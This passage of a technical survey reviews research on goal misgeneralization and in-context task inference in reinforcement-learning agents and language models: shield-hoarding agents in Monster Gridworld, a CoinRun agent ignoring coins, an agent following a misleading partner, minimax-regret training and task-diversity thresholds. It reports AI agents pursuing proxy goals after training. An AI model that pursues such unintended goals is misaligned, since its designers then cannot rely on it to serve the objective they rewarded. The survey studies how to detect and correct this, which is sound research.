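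The largest version of AdA had 533 million parameters, and its developers believed it was the largest model anyone had trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. Later work often starts instead with a language model many times larger, which already contains a good deal of knowledge about games and puzzles.

### Language models on games outside their training

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, from February 2026, applies the multi-trial set-up to Qwen3, a family of open language models. Its method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack, then tests it on a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model gets three trials (which the paper calls episodes) at each instance, with the full record of earlier trials in its prompt. Its reward is the number of trials it wins.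 For each instance, training samples four complete records and makes the choices in the more successful ones more likely.

In ORBIT, the prompt gives the objective of every game and usually its rules. For Mastermind, it includes the goal of guessing a secret three-digit code within three turns and an explanation of the feedback. The model has to infer the code, which stays the same across the three trials. It has to infer the map in the maze and the opponent's habits in rock-paper-scissors. ORBIT therefore leaves even less to infer than AdA's tasks did, since AdA often had to discover the rules of its game too.

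The fairest comparison is with a model that trained on the same games but received reward for single trials. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version. The last two columns show the number of new states a model visited after failing.

| Training | Maze, wins in trial 3 | Mastermind, wins in trial 3 | New states in trial 2 after one failure | New states in trial 3 after two failures |
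|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Reward for single trials | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

In Mastermind, ORBIT more than doubled the original model's success rate, while single-trial training gave no improvement. Its drop from 27 to 21 per cent could be chance, as there were only 256 codes. Single-trial training never rewards a model for using feedback from a previous attempt, which is most of what it needs in Mastermind. The maze result is less clear-cut, because single-trial training produced most of the gain and most of the extra exploration after a failure. The exploration figures also aren't perfectly comparable, since each model failed on a different set of instances.

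ORBIT's models sometimes wrote a summary of their earlier failures and then chose a different route. The prompt told them to use information from earlier trials but didn't tell them to reflect. The paper treats the summaries as evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't test whether the written reasoning determines the move.

With 14 billion parameters, ORBIT matched GPT-5.2, a since-replaced OpenAI model, on average across the two test games. Larger models improved most in the third trial. These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because the comparison of model sizes used the checkpoint from each run with the highest success in the third trial. The results in the table used the final checkpoint.

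Neither test game appeared in ORBIT's training, so this is a bigger change of task than AdA's 1,000 new tasks. But Qwen3's pretraining data almost certainly included text about mazes and Mastermind, so the games are new only to the reinforcement learning stage. This prior knowledge would also make it harder to test whether such a model can infer its goal. Deleting the objective from the Mastermind prompt wouldn't be enough, because a model that recognised the game from its coloured pegs could still supply the objective. The test would need an unfamiliar game in which the same moves win in some instances and lose in others, and only the reward distinguishes those instances.

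## Experiments that change the variety of training tasks

AdA scored higher when it was trained on a larger pool of tasks, but whether the extra variety changed what the agent pursued can't be determined from its scores. Smaller experiments can test this because researchers leave chosen situations out of training and then observe what the agent pursues in them. Most of these experiments show the agent its context, so they test value gating without task inference. The closest studies of task inference mostly use networks that are trained to predict sequences and receive no reward.

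### Shields after the monsters have gone

The shield game, which Shah and colleagues called Monster Gridworld, has a 14-by-14 grid. It starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and how many shields it has. Each monster has a one-in-five chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them for long.

Separate agents trained on trials (called episodes in the paper) of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and all were tested on trials of 200 steps. The rules and rewards were the same throughout. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later in a trial a trained agent has often destroyed them all. Longer training trials therefore gave an agent more experience of a grid without monsters.

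Agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, as you would expect if they ran into them only by accident.

More training on the short trials would probably not have helped, because every agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. The results average eight training runs for each trial length. The short trials also contained the necessary information, since agents received points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields lost the agents little reward, because monsters were nearly always around. Their behaviour still fell between the two extremes, so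 25-step training had produced a weak gate rather than a completely fixed value for shields.

This is the most direct evidence that variety in training can make an agent's pursuit of an object depend on context. But the context was visible, so the agents didn't have to infer it. Longer trials may also have changed more than whether monsters were present. Monsters use up shields, so an agent on a grid without monsters can carry more shields than it ever did in a 25-step trial. The short-trial agents may have responded badly to the unfamiliar shield count as well as to the absence of monsters. Training agents on 25-step trials that sometimes start without monsters would separate the two explanations.

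### Coins and trees

In the side-scrolling video game CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated an experiment by Langosco and colleagues and found that an agent trained on such levels runs to the end and typically ignores a coin placed in the middle. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent was evidently not using the coin to navigate.

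A little variety corrected this. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The training positions only had to make running to the end a worse strategy than going to the coin, and didn't have to cover the test positions. Here variety replaced one fixed value with another, because the coin is worth collecting in every level. The monsters experiment is harder because the agent has to learn when to stop pursuing something.

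Another of their grids requires a gate. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. There are at most ten trees, and an empty grid recovers extremely slowly, so the agent should chop only when trees are plentiful. It learns continuously, with no resets.

At first the agent was too clumsy to affect the number of trees much, and chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became competent, it cleared the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. It then learned to leave the last one to three trees standing, and later to wait until there were at least seven before chopping. The agent's own behaviour produced the variety it needed to learn to base chopping on the number of trees, but only after it had cleared the grid. In versions where an empty grid never recovers, the agent cut down every tree and had no chance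 to learn from it.

Shah and colleagues report that the remedy for the agent that kept following a misleading partner is also more variety, in this case a wider range of training partners. They point out that this is difficult because designers have to anticipate the relevant kinds of variety before the agent meets them.

### Why a rare exception teaches so little

If designers can't list the exceptions, they can train on a broad task distribution that may contain some. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few exceptions may not be enough. The setting is an environment with many levels, a true goal that the designers reward, and a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In the shield game, the proxy might be to collect shields and apples regardless of monsters.

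In most levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so these levels don't distinguish the two goals. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy has a return on the true goal more than $C$ below the best possible. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops when the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

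Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy satisfies this training standard and still pursues the proxy as well as possible after deployment. This is possible because a policy that is perfect on the ordinary levels and worthless on the distinguishing ones loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training, which is small enough to meet the standard. If a fraction $\beta$ of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, the policy that pursues the proxy falls more than $\beta C$ short on average. The lever that gives a reward in 99 per cent of tasks was an example of the same problem. The theorem shows that training can end with the wrong goal, but not how often this happens, which depends on the kinds of policy a network learns most easily.

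The proposed remedy is to train against the agent's worst levels instead of its average level. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. In practice an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those.

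By the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. If the level is observable, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret in all of them. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return in any level, however rare that level was originally.

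If the adversary simply minimised the agent's return instead of maximising regret, it could present impossible levels forever and teach the agent nothing. Every policy scores badly on an impossible level, so the return is low but the regret is zero.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent has to infer its task. Suppose the agent chooses once between the lever, worth 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B, and the safe 0.5. An agent that sees the task can avoid regret, but one that can't see it loses 0.3 in B if it always pulls the lever and 0.3 in A if it always plays safe. The best it can guarantee is an expected loss of 0.15 in either task, by choosing between the two options with equal probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified bound for hidden levels that allows for this unavoidable loss.

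Minimax training could still change what such an agent pursues. In the one-choice problem, an adversary would present A and B equally often, even if the designers' distribution contained 99 per cent A. In Bayesian terms, the prior on A would fall from 0.99 to 0.5, so under the one-step rule the agent would abandon the lever after one loss instead of four in a row.

Both theorems assume that the proxy and true goals are fixed. The remedy also requires that designers can train the agent in levels that distinguish the two goals and reward it correctly there. If every level available before deployment has monsters, no selection of those levels will teach the agent what to do when there are no monsters.

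### Keys, chests and cheese

The shield game closely resembles Keys and Chests, one of the environments in which Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses up a key to open each chest, so a key is useful only while there is a chest left to open.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so the agent should collect every key. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so collecting more than three keys wastes time. They also built two mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner in one maze and on a dish in the other. The agents see the whole maze and have no recurrent memory, so these environments again test gating or goal choice without inference.

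In all three environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which drew fresh levels from the fixed mix, produced agents with the wrong goal in Keys and Chests and in the corner maze until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1 per cent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun. The share needed to teach an agent to tell two goals apart therefore varies a good deal even between simple games, so designers cannot rely on a general figure.

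The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels and keeps the edited versions that cause high regret. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. As the theory predicts, the adversaries usually presented distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

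To measure regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in each level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed it exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. Most real tasks don't allow this calculation, so they also tried estimating it with the highest return the agent had ever obtained in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. When there are only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so its best past return is a poor estimate of what was possible, and the level appears to have little regret.

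This weakness matters particularly for an agent with a fixed habit. If it has always pulled the lever in task B, it has no record of the better return from the safe option, so an adversary that relies on past returns may never select B for further training. AdA's curriculum, which selects tasks by prediction error, has a similar weakness.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test with edits that could, ACCEL kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Designers may therefore not have to identify each exception themselves if the editor can produce it. In the shield game, an editor could do this by deleting monsters but not by only moving them.

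### Training on one goal after another

Training on a mixture of tasks gives an agent repeated chances to compare them. Developers often train systems in stages instead, and later stages may never return to the earlier goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents pursue after training in stages.

Brown and Young's agents see images of the small random mazes they move through. In each stage of training, an agent earns 1 point for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach one. The objects come in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then retrained a copy of each agent on each red or black goal. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190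 with harmless distractor objects in the mazes.

Brown and Young then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which gave 276 different pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Choices were fairly consistent, even though the agents had trained with one goal object at a time. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

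The most recent goal only partly determined those preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Shapes also usually influenced preferences more than colours did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. These rankings probably reflect the agents' type of image-processing network, which earlier research had found to favour shape over colour.

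When two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left less room for the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young model this with a list $w$ of hidden values and a table $S$ of how strongly features affect learning and one another. The value of an object with features $\phi$ is

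$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$$

and the higher this value, the more likely the agent is to pursue the object. Training on a goal raises its value towards a fixed level.

In a simplified version, all features are equally influential, start at zero and don't affect one another, and training raises the goal's total value to 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the other 0.5, divided equally between red and cross. Red ends up at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. The old shape is now worth twice as much as the new one, even though the agent has learned to pursue red crosses well.

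The full model has 57 fitted parameters shared across all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88 per cent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last goal was correct for 77 per cent. A version that used both goals but not their order was correct for 87 per cent, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order. The model also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents reasonably well when Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents.

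They found that agents trained on more distinct features went on to pursue more objects. In this experiment, variety broadened the agents' values without making them conditional. This is not very surprising, because without distractors, an agent that trains on red crosses in its second stage never meets a blue diamond there. Keeping its old value for blue diamonds therefore doesn't reduce its reward, and it gets no signal that the old goal is no longer rewarded. In the longer trials of Monster Gridworld, by contrast, the agent met shields in both kinds of situation and lost apples when it chose badly.

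Brown and Young didn't train any agents on a mixture of goals, so their results don't show that mixing would have produced a gate. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, used one learning algorithm, and used at most two training stages. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that adding more goals to an agent's history will by itself teach it when each goal applies.

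### Recalling a trained task or working out a new one

When the context is hidden, the variety of training tasks also affects how a network uses evidence about its task. Researchers have studied this most closely in transformers trained to predict sequences, because this setting lets researchers calculate the exact predictions that different strategies would produce.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare two strategies that use Bayes' rule to infer the current task but start from different priors. A memorising predictor's prior includes only the training tasks, while a generalising predictor's prior is the wider distribution that produced them.

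One of their settings uses urns. Suppose a network was trained on two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and is then given 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. The memorising predictor assigns odds of about a trillion to one to the first urn, so it predicts red with probability 0.8. A generalising predictor that initially treats every proportion as equally likely gives a probability of about 0.6. The memorising predictor uses the draws to infer the task, but it can choose only between the two urns it was trained on.

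In 2023 Raventós and colleagues reported that the number of training tasks determines which strategy a transformer uses for linear regression. A transformer trained on few tasks behaved as if no others were possible, but one trained on enough tasks could also solve new ones from the same source. Researchers came to call the point where this change occurs a task-diversity threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the effect with urns, linear regression and a classification problem, but found that the threshold also depends on the length of training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like the generalising predictor, then switched to behaving like the memorising one with more training. The time before this switch increased more than proportionally with the number of tasks. An agent that handles new tasks well halfway through training might therefore lose that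 ability by the end, even as its training score improves.

One explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising strategy usually predicts the training data better, but it is more complicated because the network has to store every task. Networks tend to learn simpler solutions first and move to more complicated ones when enough data favours them. A model based on this idea closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training without using their weights.

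In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the two strategies inside a network. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had its own transition probabilities. To find which connections mattered, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

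They found separate circuits for generalising and memorising. In the generalising circuit, the first layer records which state came before each state in the sequence. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and identifies what followed them, so the network can estimate the transition probabilities of a chain that was not in its training data. In the memorising circuit, the network combines evidence from across the sequence into a representation of which chain generated it, and this representation changes how later layers respond. The memorising circuit is the more obvious example of a gate, because an internal task variable switches the network between stored responses, but it fails on new chains.

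Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in task variety, with different causes. Below the first, the memorising circuit forms before the better generalising circuit can. Above it, the generalising circuit forms first, but memorisation may later replace it. Above the second, the network seems unable to store and retrieve the individual chains reliably, so it continues to generalise however long training lasts. Just below the second threshold, the switch to memorisation takes a very long time, and halving the distance to the threshold makes the generalising period about four times as long. The storage explanation is their hypothesis, which they support with measurements and a simplified model.

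A large number of tasks may still cover a narrow range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from their range using linear functions of ten variables. Each function corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training functions from a cap around one pole and varied the angle between the pole and the cap's edge from 15 degrees to 180 degrees, which covers the whole sphere.

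Transformers trained on functions from narrow caps predicted well for new functions inside the cap and poorly for functions far outside it. When the caps reached about 120 degrees, the networks did about equally well on the entire sphere, including directions almost opposite the pole. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees. Similar transitions occurred with nonlinear functions.

The training range was wider than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a cap extending 120 degrees from the pole covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, and one extending 135 degrees covers more than 99 per cent. Still, the networks had no examples of the functions least like those in the middle of the training range.

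The number of functions mattered as well. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 functions from caps of different widths. Some models did well only on the functions they had trained on, some also handled new functions within the cap, and some handled functions outside it too. The number of functions a model needed depended on the width of the cap. Adding thousands of grids with different arrangements of monsters may likewise help an agent with new arrangements but not with a grid that has no monsters.

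The wide-cap result also conflicts with the Bayesian account of training. An ideal Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap can never infer a function outside it. The transformers did better than this ideal on the excluded functions because they hadn't learned the training prior exactly. An imperfect learner may therefore adapt to a task that had zero probability in its training distribution. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

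### How far regression carries over to agents

The sequence results apply most directly to an agent's predictions. A network could plausibly learn to estimate the reward from an action by the same kind of process, especially since the argument that RL² learns Bayesian behaviour treats action values as predictions. If so, training with too few tasks, too narrow a range or too much repetition could make it recall familiar reward functions when it needs to infer a new one.

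An agent also has to collect its own evidence, whereas a regression network receives the correct answer for every example, whatever it guessed. An agent that never picks up a shield gets no evidence about whether shields are rewarding in its current task, and one that always picks up shields may never discover that apples were the better choice. Regression training also penalises every prediction error, but valuing an object wrongly reduces an agent's return only when it leads to a worse action.

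Also, only the function changes between the regression tasks, and the objective is always to reduce prediction error. Working out the function is therefore more like finding out whether there are monsters on the dark grid than like switching from one terminal value to another.

There is no good basis for applying these numbers to other environments. A 120-degree cap has no obvious equivalent for mazes or shields, and coins in the last fifth of a level were enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. The effect of long training may also differ, because Wurgaft and colleagues used a fixed set of tasks that a network could eventually memorise, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new mazes throughout ordinary training. In the dish maze, training for much longer made agents slightly more robust to the wrong goal. Agents are probably most likely to fall back on memorised tasks when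 developers reuse a limited pool.

### Variety that leaves nothing to infer

An agent may not need to infer anything from its history even when the hidden tasks vary widely. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hidden wind that pushes an agent across a grid. After a while the agent tends to be on the downwind side, so its position is evidence about the wind. Once the agent is against the wall, the wind can't push it any further and has little effect on its next move.

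They measure how much a predictor would gain from being told the hidden context when it already sees the current state $s$ and action $a$. For a context $\theta$ and next state $s'$, this predictive headroom is

$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(T_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar T(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

where $T_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the next state in context $\theta$, and $\bar T$ averages them over the contexts that remain plausible given the state and action. If headroom is zero, an ideal predictor with no memory does as well as one that has been told the context.

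They estimated it for three environments, using 5,000 trials of random actions in each. The first two are versions of the same grid, one with wind and one where actions fail at a hidden rate. In the third, one of four hidden corners attracts a moving object. The table separates the effect of where the agent goes from the effect of what its state reveals. Higher numbers mean knowing the context would improve prediction more.

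| Hidden context | Fixed reference states, original context probabilities | Visited states, original context probabilities | Visited states, context probabilities given the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Rate of failed actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom for the wind falls from 0.871 to 0.620 because the agent spends much of its time where the wind has less effect. The larger fall, to 0.077, comes from taking into account which winds were likely to have brought the agent to its current position. Headroom also fell by almost 90 per cent for the attracting corner, where all trials had the same length, so a large fall can occur without unequal trial lengths. Unequal lengths could still account for some of the fall for the wind, since trials in which the agent reaches the goal early contribute fewer steps. For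 failed actions, headroom was low from the start because the possible failure rates led to similar predictions.

Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position at intervals while keeping the wind the same. Headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411 with a move every ten steps, and to 0.723 with a move every two steps. In the corner environment, moving the object every ten steps without changing its velocity raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473, because the velocity had indicated the direction of the pull. The moves also changed which states the agent visited, so the increases don't come entirely from removing evidence about the context.

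A similar problem could arise on the dark version of the shield grid. Each monster an agent meets uses up a shield, so an agent carrying ten shields has reason to think that monsters are few. It could learn to stop collecting shields at that point without remembering past events. The value it places on shields would then depend on a visible number, and good performance across thousands of hidden arrangements would not be evidence that it had inferred its task.

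These measurements are limited because the agents moved at random. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. A trained agent would visit different states, perhaps avoiding the walls, so its headroom could be higher or lower. The measure also covers only the next step, and the reward function was the same in every context.

Researchers could apply the same calculation to reward. On the lit grid, if shields earn a point in half of the tasks and nothing in the others, knowing the task is worth about 0.69, in the same units as the table, on the first step where the agent picks up a shield. For a predictor with no memory, this benefit stays at that level, since nothing visible shows whether shields earn a point. Displaying a running score beside the number of apples collected would remove almost all of the benefit after the first shield. The task would then no longer test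 inference as intended, because an agent could solve it by reading the screen.

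## Tests in situations that training left out

In Monster Gridworld, the agents could see that the monsters had gone. On the lit grid, an agent can tell only from its reward whether shields are worth a point, so it would have to notice that something it usually pursues no longer earns points. Few tests outside the training distribution isolate this ability. Most change a maze's layout or a robot arm's task, so a low score may only mean that the agent lacks a skill. The agent that kept following a misleading partner is a clearer case, because it moved skilfully, lost points by following the partner, and received those losses as an input.

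### A partner that leads the wrong way

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world of hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a hidden order, drawn at random for each episode, and can follow that order in either direction. The first sphere always earns a point. After that, each correct sphere earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and going straight back to the sphere the agent has just left earns nothing. With five spheres there are 12 possible orders, so a guess is right one time in 12.

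In training, the agent usually doesn't have to guess the order, because a scripted partner visits the spheres correctly. The partner disappears and reappears at random, so the agent has to remember the route as well as follow it. The agent gets no reward for following, but an additional training objective makes its recurrent network predict where the partner is, which encourages it to pay attention to the partner.

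To measure how much the agent gains from its partner, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its score when the partner stays throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), leaves halfway ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the partner's own score $E$:

$$CT=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}\right)-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

An agent that needs no partner scores about 0. One that follows its partner perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route scores about 1.

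In a test of 1,000 trials, the trained agent copied its partner's direction in every cycle it completed, although the opposite direction gave the same reward. It could still learn and recall the route when noise affected up to about 30 per cent of the partner's movement, even though it had never met such noise in training.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", which always goes to an incorrect next sphere and never disappears. In 100 tests in worlds with five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and did far worse than a random policy, which usually scores 0 or 1. It could do so badly because two of the other four spheres are wrong from any sphere, and a path can go from one wrong sphere to the next indefinitely. An agent that copied such a path exactly would gain a point at the first sphere and lose one at every sphere after that, scoring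 −8 after ten spheres.

### Why the penalties didn't change its mind

Perhaps the agent had no concept of a bad partner. All its training partners were nearly perfect, and if it gave bad partners zero prior probability, no evidence could change that. It would then have to attribute the penalties to something else, such as its own mistakes. In training, an agent following a good partner also loses a point if it enters the wrong sphere by mistake, and the best response is to follow more closely.

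Alternatively, the agent may never have learned to use reward to check whether its partner is right. When the partner is always right, its path reveals the order, and the reward adds almost no information. Using the reward input to choose where to go next would then have done little to improve the agent's performance during training.

The agent's training history favours the second explanation. Bhoopchand and colleagues first trained a similar agent on an easy version of the task, with four spheres on flat, open ground. It learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to manage without the partner. In this last phase it tried different orders of visiting the spheres, used the reward to find the correct one, and went round them more efficiently than the partner. Its $CT$ score fell towards zero because it no longer needed help.

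The agent that met the anti-expert never reached that phase. Its curriculum made the worlds harder when $CT$ rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. This was meant to preserve the agent's ability to learn from others, but it also kept the agent dependent on its partner. The agent never learned to solve the task alone, which it needed to do when its partner was the anti-expert.

The activity of one unit in the network's memory is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The unit became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward the agent received there, but other units may well have recorded the reward.

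The two explanations are compatible. An ideal agent that was certain of its partner would not need reward to check the partner's choices, so training towards that ideal could easily produce a network that ignores reward. But the explanations predict different results if the agent practises using reward while its partners remain trustworthy. In further training, the partner could visit three spheres in the correct order and then stand still, in full view. Only two orders would remain possible, and the reward at the next sphere would show which was right. Researchers could then bring back the anti-expert. If the agent now abandoned it after a few penalties, the earlier failure was due to a lack of practice in using reward. If the agent used reward beside a stationary partner but still followed the anti-expert, the cause would be its certainty that a moving partner is right.

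Bhoopchand and colleagues propose, but didn't test, training with a wider range of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy. Their curriculum varied the partner's speed and how often it disappeared, but not whether it was right. Shah and colleagues tried more varied training in other environments, including Monster Gridworld and CoinRun, but not with this agent.

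There is some reason to expect the remedy to work, because following a bad partner loses a point at nearly every sphere. Even a small share of bad partners would therefore provide a much stronger training signal than a few safe grids provide to an agent that hoards shields. But the agent must not be able to recognise bad partners by an easier cue, such as how they move. If every bad partner in training moved jerkily, the agent could learn to avoid jerky partners and still follow a smooth one to the wrong spheres.

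### An estimate of value that starts afresh

Instead of widening the training, designers can give the network better evidence about the current task. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, run an ordinary reinforcement-learning routine alongside an RL² network. The routine starts from scratch in each task and uses only that task's data to estimate the return from each action. The network then receives

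$$\hat{s}_t=\left(s_t,\;Q^t(s_t,\cdot),\;N^t(s_t,\cdot)\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $Q^t$ contains the latest estimate for each action and $N^t$ contains the number of times the agent has tried each action there. It also receives the usual history of actions and rewards.

If a lever has failed on all ten pulls in the current task, its estimated reward is zero, however often levers gave rewards in training. A network that learned a strong tendency to pull the lever could still pull it despite the estimate. But the network now receives the evidence against the lever in a form that doesn't depend on the training distribution.

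Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a version of RL² that also used transformers. For the test on five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, they changed the distribution of the arms' reward probabilities from uniform to normal, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. RL³ earned 434.9 and RL² earned 430.2, each with a standard error of 2.8, a gap small enough to be chance. They included the bandits mainly to check that RL³'s extra inputs did no harm.

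In another test, on random worlds with ten states, the changed worlds had more predictable transitions than the training worlds. With up to 500 steps of interaction, RL² and RL³ did about equally well on familiar worlds, and RL³ did slightly better on the changed ones. With longer interaction, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse on both kinds of world. Much of RL²'s weakness here therefore came from difficulty using a long history, which hurt it even when the tasks had not changed.

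The researchers also used 13 by 13 grids in which the agent observes only its coordinates and has to learn by experience where the obstacles, slippery squares and deadly squares are. They tested five changes, such as more obstacles, more deadly squares, or goals only in the corners, and RL³ scored higher than RL² on all of them. RL²'s own score improved when moves stopped going astray at random, because the new grids were easier. These results come from the median of three training runs.

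The goal remains worth reaching in all these grids, so the tests measure how well an agent finds its way in unfamiliar conditions. Nothing that earned reward in training stops earning it in the tests. A square that earned points in every training grid but lost them in the test would create a conflict between the agent's fresh estimate and its old habit.

### Rewards that training never offered

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to such a test by changing what earns reward. They compare ordinary meta-RL with behaviour foundation models, which practise without any reward from the designers and learn policies for many possible reward functions. Such a model describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and represents a reward function by a list of weights $z$ on those features. In a new task,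 it looks for the weights that best explain the rewards received so far:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\left(r_i-\phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2$$

It then follows the policy it learned for $z^*$. If one of the features recorded that the agent had just picked up a shield, and shields gave no reward in the current task, the weight on that feature would fall towards zero regardless of the reward shields had given in other tasks. In effect, the designers built value gating into the method.

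Their own system, MetaBFM, combines both approaches in one network. In reward-following mode it behaves like an ordinary meta-RL agent, and in inference mode it fits $z^*$ and acts on it. The designers choose the mode after training, without changing the weights.

One experiment used a simulated two-legged walker. The agents trained on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints and friction, but were rewarded only for walking. The tests used unfamiliar bodies and sometimes a new reward for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch. Ordinary meta-RL failed to follow the new rewards. MetaBFM in inference mode kept improving over many more trials than the two in each training episode.

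The ordinary agent's failure resembles the second explanation of the anti-expert case. During training, the agent had to infer what kind of body it had but never what task to perform, so it had no reason to learn to infer its goal from the reward. Its low score doesn't show what it did instead. It may have kept walking forward, which would be a clear case of a fixed value, or it may have moved aimlessly.

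A simpler navigation task with wind gave a similar result. The training goals covered three quarters of the map. For goals in the remaining quarter, MetaBFM's inference mode did much better than ordinary meta-RL and kept improving for more than 20 trials, although training episodes had only three. For new goals in the quarters covered in training, its reward-following mode nearly matched ordinary meta-RL.

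The hardest test was ML45, part of the Meta-World benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects on a table. ML45 has 45 kinds of task for training and five others for testing. MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL on the training tasks but failed on all five test tasks in both modes.

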